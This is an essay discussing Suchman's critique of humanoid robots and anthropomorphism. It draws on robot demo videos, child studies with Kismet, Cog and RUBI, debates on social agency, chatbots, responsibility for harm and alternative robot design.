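Suchman criticizes the Kismet films for making the robot's abilities look lasting and reliable. Her criticism applies to robot films more widely, because a film needs only one successful attempt and a useful robot has to succeed many times in a row. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one good take in 100 attempts. Even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

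HRI Podcast's *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised* (2024) applies this point to Boston Dynamics, whose popular films show robots dancing and doing parkour. The robots do perform the stunts, but in a highly controlled setting, and the company films the one success after a hundred or so failures.

Humanoid robots can do far more now than Kismet could. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes a gala in Beijing in February 2026 at which humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed a fluid martial-arts routine in perfect time with human performers. Their performance was not a trick of editing. But they were performing a routine their makers had prepared, while a robot in a household or factory keeps encountering things its makers have not prepared it for.

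Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) still finds a "significant gap" between such performances and doing the same tasks reliably in the real world. Humanoids are working at Hyundai and BMW sites, but TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* describes these deployments as trials. Rodney Brooks, who supervised Aryananda's thesis on Mertz, is optimistic about robots in general. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), he calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, thanks largely to cheap parts developed for phones and scooters, but as the title indicates, he does not accept videos as proof that a robot is ready.

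Remote operators add a different problem, because a person may be controlling even a reliable performance. When Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, Elon Musk told the guests that Optimus was "not a canned video". That was true, but press reports soon established that people were remotely controlling some of what the robots did. Guests therefore couldn't tell just from being in the room whether the robots were acting on their own. The practice seems to have continued, as AI Directory's *Experts say viral humanoid robot videos can mislead viewers*, a summary of the Ars Technica article, lists human control among the things that demonstrations often hide.

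Demonstrations can therefore still mislead viewers about a robot's reliability and independence, though much less about its movements. Some companies have begun to show their robots' remaining limits. The British firm Humanoid released a film of its robots packing olive oil into a bag extremely slowly, without human control. Gizmodo's *This Video of Hilariously Slow Robots Putting Olive Oil in a Bag* praised the company for not hiding the robots' slowness.

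## What the article adds to the debate on anthropomorphism

Researchers use "anthropomorphism" to mean both attributing human traits to a robot and designing robots that invite this. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) cites a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions of the word, though the most common practice was to give none. Axelsson and Shevlin propose keeping "anthropomorphism" for what users perceive and using "anthropomimesis" for the human-like features that developers build in. Users can anthropomorphise a robot with almost no such features, as when someone names a robot vacuum cleaner.

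Their distinction helps to separate three questions:

- Do people treat robots as subjects?
- Should designers encourage them to?
- How does a particular encounter make something a subject or an object?

The debate on anthropomorphism includes the questions of whether people treat robots as partners, whether they should, and how this happens. Observation can answer the first, while the second also requires an ethical judgement. Suchman's article is about the third. In her reading of the Mertz video, she takes it for granted that visitors sometimes treat the robot as a partner, and follows how they start and stop doing so.

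### Sixty children meet Kismet and Cog

Cynthia Breazeal argues for social cues on practical grounds. People already know how to read faces, voices and gaze, so they can use a robot that relies on these cues without training. The cues can also prompt people to help the robot. In 1999 Breazeal and Anne Foerst reasoned that an infant-like appearance could encourage people to treat a robot as "a cute creature in need of protection and care".

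Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, objects that such machines only appear to understand. She and Breazeal nevertheless studied together how children respond to them. In the summer of 2001, they and Brian Scassellati, Cog's chief developer, introduced sixty children to Kismet and Cog. Their paper, *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, although several it describes were between 5 and 7. Each child spent about twenty minutes with a robot while researchers were present, then had an interview and took part in a group session.

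The robots often malfunctioned. Kismet's microphone failed at times, and one of Cog's arms never worked during the sessions. The children decided that Kismet was deaf, shy, asleep or speaking a foreign language, and rarely treated the robots as broken machines. One six-year-old, who knew no Korean, was sure that Kismet was speaking it.

Scassellati did not want children to leave thinking that Cog was alive, so he showed thirty of them the computers that ran it and the monitors displaying its camera feeds, then let them control its movements. This had very little visible effect. Blair, aged nine, had earlier said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After moving it herself, she said it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it".

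The study is good evidence that many children treat a sociable robot as a subject on first meeting, even when it works badly. It is weaker evidence about why they do so, because the families had volunteered for a study about robots and the researchers did not include an ordinary toy for comparison. The researchers also sometimes prompted a child with questions such as "Can you try to get Cog to wave at you?", which implies that Cog can respond to a request.

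A child who treats a robot as a subject does not necessarily believe it is one. Samantha, aged six, gave Kismet a clay birthday cake, asked "Was it good?" and answered "Yep!" for it, as children do with dolls.

### Threatening a boundary and restating it

The study also helps to explain a sentence from page 133 of "Subject Objects" that Gemeinboeck (2017) quotes in *Creative Robotics*. In it, Suchman places the humanoid robot "provocatively on the boundary of subjects and objects". The robot threatens to break down that boundary while also "reiterat[ing] its founding identities and differences".

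Humanoid robots both threaten and preserve the division between subjects and objects. The threat is more obvious, because a machine can now return a greeting, which only a subject could do before. But builders achieve this by giving the robot a face, a name, a voice and moods of its own, which are the marks of a separate individual. This moves one machine closer to the subjects, but it leaves in place the assumption that everything is either a subject or an object, along with a familiar picture of what a subject is.

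During one visit, Steven, aged 13, thought the robot Cog was reaching out to say "hi", but then said that it could never be a good friend because it had no heart and no strong emotions. His friend Philip, aged 12, agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak". Cog seemed enough like a person for the boys to want to explain how it differed from one, and they did so using a very traditional idea of what makes people special.

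Turkle had seen children use computers in this way since the early electronic toys. Children used to compare what people and machines could do, but with sociable robots they compared how each could relate to others. So people may keep the boundary between people and machines while changing their reasons for it, a possibility Suchman does not mention in her sentence. The researchers prompted the comparison, however, since their standard interview topics included whether the robot could be a friend.

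*The Trouble of Robot Bodies* (Dunstan, 2026) contains only the first half of Suchman's idea. Dunstan, who leads a creative robotics laboratory in Sydney, writes that robots disrupt the categories of subject and object and "reconfigure the world by their being". Suchman would add that a robot can astonish people without changing their categories much. She would also doubt that a robot does anything just by existing, without people to arrange the encounter.

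### A robot with flat batteries

A study at a university preschool in San Diego shows most fully how much those people contribute. *When a robot is social* (Alač, Movellan and Tanaka, 2011) argues that a robot's social agency depends on the arrangement of bodies and space around it. For more than two years, Morana Alač's project followed a team designing RUBI, a plump yellow robot for toddlers. In one game, RUBI's screen showed a picture of a toy and a child put that toy in the robot's hand. A sensor recognised the toy, and RUBI thanked the child.

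One day RUBI's batteries were too weak to run its computers, so the lead researcher and a teacher decided to practise the game without it. They sat on the floor with two girls and some plastic food, and the researcher had his back to the robot.

Greg, who had just turned two, came in and looked at the group, then at RUBI. He put his hands on a toy pizza that the teacher was holding, let go, and looked at RUBI again. The teacher seems to have thought he was interested in the researcher, so she passed the pizza to him. Greg grabbed it, ignored her prompt to say thank you, and stepped towards the robot. The researcher saw where Greg was looking, leaned over and waved RUBI's hand. Greg gave the robot the pizza, and the researcher said "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice. The researcher kept moving the robot for the rest of the session while the children handed it toys.

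Alač and colleagues ask who was talking when the robot RUBI said "thank you". The researcher supplied RUBI's voice and movement, but only because Greg kept looking at it, and Greg knew the game from earlier visits. Alač and colleagues conclude that "the robot is in fact social", though not solely because of its body or its program.

On another visit, the team tried to remove the adults' influence. The researcher sat between two small robots, one motionless and one controlled by a hidden operator, and pretended to read. A toddler pointed at a robot and said "Look", but the researcher kept his eyes on the book. The children glanced at the robot when it moved, then found other things to do and eventually left the room.

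Toddlers played with a robot that wasn't running when an adult helped, and lost interest in a moving one when he did not. This suggests that social cues alone do not hold children's attention, which matters both to Breazeal's hopes for such cues and to Turkle's fears about them. But the visits involved different robots, and the researcher himself concluded that refusing to intervene had been an intervention. An adult who ignores a pointing toddler might make any toy less appealing.

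### Was it only make-believe?

In *What makes a robot 'social'?* (2017), Raya Jones, a social scientist at Cardiff University, reinterprets the scene with Greg. She holds that a genuine social agent needs "dialogicality", roughly the ability to take a stance of one's own and have others recognise it. RUBI had no stance. In her reading, the people were playing make-believe around a prop, and Greg's gesture did not make RUBI a social being, just as it did not make the plastic pizza real. The people were also competing for control. Greg seized a toy that interested the adults, the researcher regained some control by acting as puppeteer, and the teacher kept putting Greg's intentions into words for him.

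Jones worries that accounts of this kind neglect human psychology when they spread agency across people and machines. Her objection also applies to Suchman, because she sees Alač's position as parallel to Suchman's view of agency.

Alač and colleagues had already considered the comparison with puppets. They reply that a puppeteer plans a performance, whereas this researcher had meant to leave RUBI out until Greg drew him in. The children also remembered a robot that moved and responded. Alač and colleagues quote Turkle's account of meeting Cog to show how strong that impression can be. She knew it was a machine, but when its eyes followed her across the laboratory, she wanted it to prefer her to another visitor. Such an impression helps explain why Greg chose RUBI, but it does not mean that RUBI has a point of view.

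The best reply is to concede that much. Jones asks what RUBI was, while Suchman asks how people come to treat something as a subject on a particular occasion. Calling the scene make-believe does not explain how a toddler and two adults began the game without first agreeing on it. To explain that, Jones herself relies on the glances and gestures that Alač recorded. Her objection is strong against the claim that the robot was "in fact social", but much weaker against Suchman's reading of Mertz, in which "obliging" visitors do a great deal to keep the conversation going.

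*Social robots as depictions of social agents* offers a way to accept both that people are engaging in make-believe and that they take it seriously. People talk to a robot as if it were a person or a pet while knowing that it is an artefact. When it stops moving, they have to decide whether the agent has fallen asleep or the battery has died. If they treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, much as an audience treats a character on stage, they can hold both attitudes at once. Suchman's account of Mertz differs slightly because visitors alternate between the two attitudes. Interviewing people straight after such an encounter might show which description fits better.

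### Chatbots have no hand to wave

Only part of this debate applies to chatbots. Turkle's concern does, because a program can seem to understand people without having a body. She had already seen this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions. Users avoided remarks that might confuse it, to protect the illusion that it understood them.

Alač's argument depends much more on bodies. A chatbot has no hand for anyone to wave and no place on the floor among the toddlers. Mertz's visitors could turn to one another and laugh, which made the robot an object again, but someone typing alone has nobody to turn to. Suchman's question still applies to chatbots, but answering it would take different evidence, such as how people word their messages and what they do when a reply makes no sense.

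Chatbots also weaken one of Jones's points. She could say that RUBI's voice was really an adult's, but no operator composes a language model's replies during a conversation. However, she also requires a social agent to take a stance and be responsible for it, and we cannot tell from fluent replies whether a chatbot can do that.

### Harm and who answers for it

Discover's blog post *The Turkle Test* retells an incident from Turkle's research at MIT. Kismet malfunctioned while a 12-year-old called Estelle was visiting. She became convinced that it had stopped talking because it did not like her, and she sullenly withdrew to eat the researchers' snacks. The team held an emergency meeting about the ethics of exposing a child to a robot whose faults made it seem uninterested in her.

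Axelsson and Shevlin's distinction gives one way to assign responsibility. They suggest that users may be responsible when a response comes from their own unusual perceptions, and designers when it follows from aggressively human-like design. Designers may also be responsible for responses to a less human-like machine if its users are vulnerable, as children are. On this view, Kismet's designers bear considerable responsibility in Estelle's case.

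In Suchman's approach, other people also matter to the explanation. RUBI was switched off when Greg gave it the pizza, so neither its programming nor his perception can fully explain what happened without the part played by the adults in the room. In Estelle's case, one would also ask who decided to run the session with an unreliable robot, what they had told her about it, and whether anyone offered her another explanation for its silence. The answers could show how her distress came about and who could have prevented it.

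They could not show whether the distress amounted to harm, or how serious it was. Judging that requires a standard, such as the child's wellbeing or her right not to be deceived, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise. A close description of a lonely man's afternoon with a robot might be the same whether the robot relieved his loneliness or gave his family an excuse not to visit. Suchman's principle that people must answer for the boundaries they draw helps identify who is accountable, but not what they have done wrong.

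Suchman's approach is more useful for detecting deception because it looks at the whole arrangement. When RUBI's team controlled a robot remotely at the preschool, they hid in a side room behind a one-way screen. Alač and colleagues never saw them reveal this at the end of a session. An account of only the robot and the toddlers would have left out the hidden operators.

Dunstan is concerned with a slower kind of harm. She describes hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across several countries before someone in Philadelphia decapitated it. She thinks hitting a lifelike body could affect people's empathy even if the robot feels nothing, and she compares this to parents teaching children not to break their toys. This prediction about later behavior is plausible, but testing it would mean following people over time, which neither her essay nor a close reading of one encounter can do.

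### From criticism to design

Artists and designers have used "Subject Objects" as a reason to build different machines. Gemeinboeck, who makes robotic art, introduced a 2017 issue of *The Fibreculture Journal* by describing her encounter with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. It complimented her on her dress and shoes, and she replied politely before learning that it understood only Japanese. She quotes Suchman's call for "slowing down the rhetorics of humanlike machines" and paying close attention to material practices.

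Among the contributors to the issue, Paul Granjon defended art robots that might bite. Lian Loke worked with dancers to find out how a robot could fall expressively, although engineers usually treat falling as a failure. Elena Knox used very humanlike female robots in performances that exposed the stereotypes behind them.

Feminist researchers have applied similar ideas to robots' gender. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia (2022) shifts attention from the gender a robot has to the ways roboticists gender it during development and testing. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), robots that look more human tend to seem less gender-neutral, and facial features make people more likely to assign a robot a gender. A designer who wants a robot to look both human and gender-neutral may therefore have to compromise.

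The effects of gendering are less clear. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* also cites a 2018 study in which people judged a robot equally competent whether or not its apparent gender matched the stereotype for its job. Gendering may still cause other harms, such as making it seem natural that assistants should be female, but these need separate evidence.

The most ambitious proposal is the "social machine" in *Beyond the Command* (Wagman and Parks, 2021). Wagman and Parks reject four common ways of thinking about robots, as tools, human companions, animals and slaves. A social machine would differ from all of these and could have an equal relationship with people. They challenge designers to avoid human-like figures and to create relations of "mutuality".

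Their example for the first is Blendie, a blender by the artist Kelly Dobson that spins faster when a person growls at a higher pitch. Suchman noticed that visitors became a little robotic as they adapted to Mertz. Dobson makes that adaptation the purpose of a machine that nobody would mistake for a person.

Suchman's work gives weaker support to the case for mutuality. Wagman and Parks quote her as saying that "mutual" refers to a kind of collaboration "characteristic of those beings whom we identify as sentient organisms". They take her to mean that mutual understanding becomes possible when a person perceives a robot as a subject. But the quoted words read more naturally as reserving mutuality for beings that people identify as sentient.

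Wagman and Parks also quote Suchman's hope for a kinship with machines that goes beyond "narrow instrumentalism" while "resisting restagings of the model Human". Blendie arguably meets both conditions. A machine with its own needs and a claim to equal treatment meets the second less easily, because it closely resembles the independent individual that builders of humanoid robots were already trying to copy.
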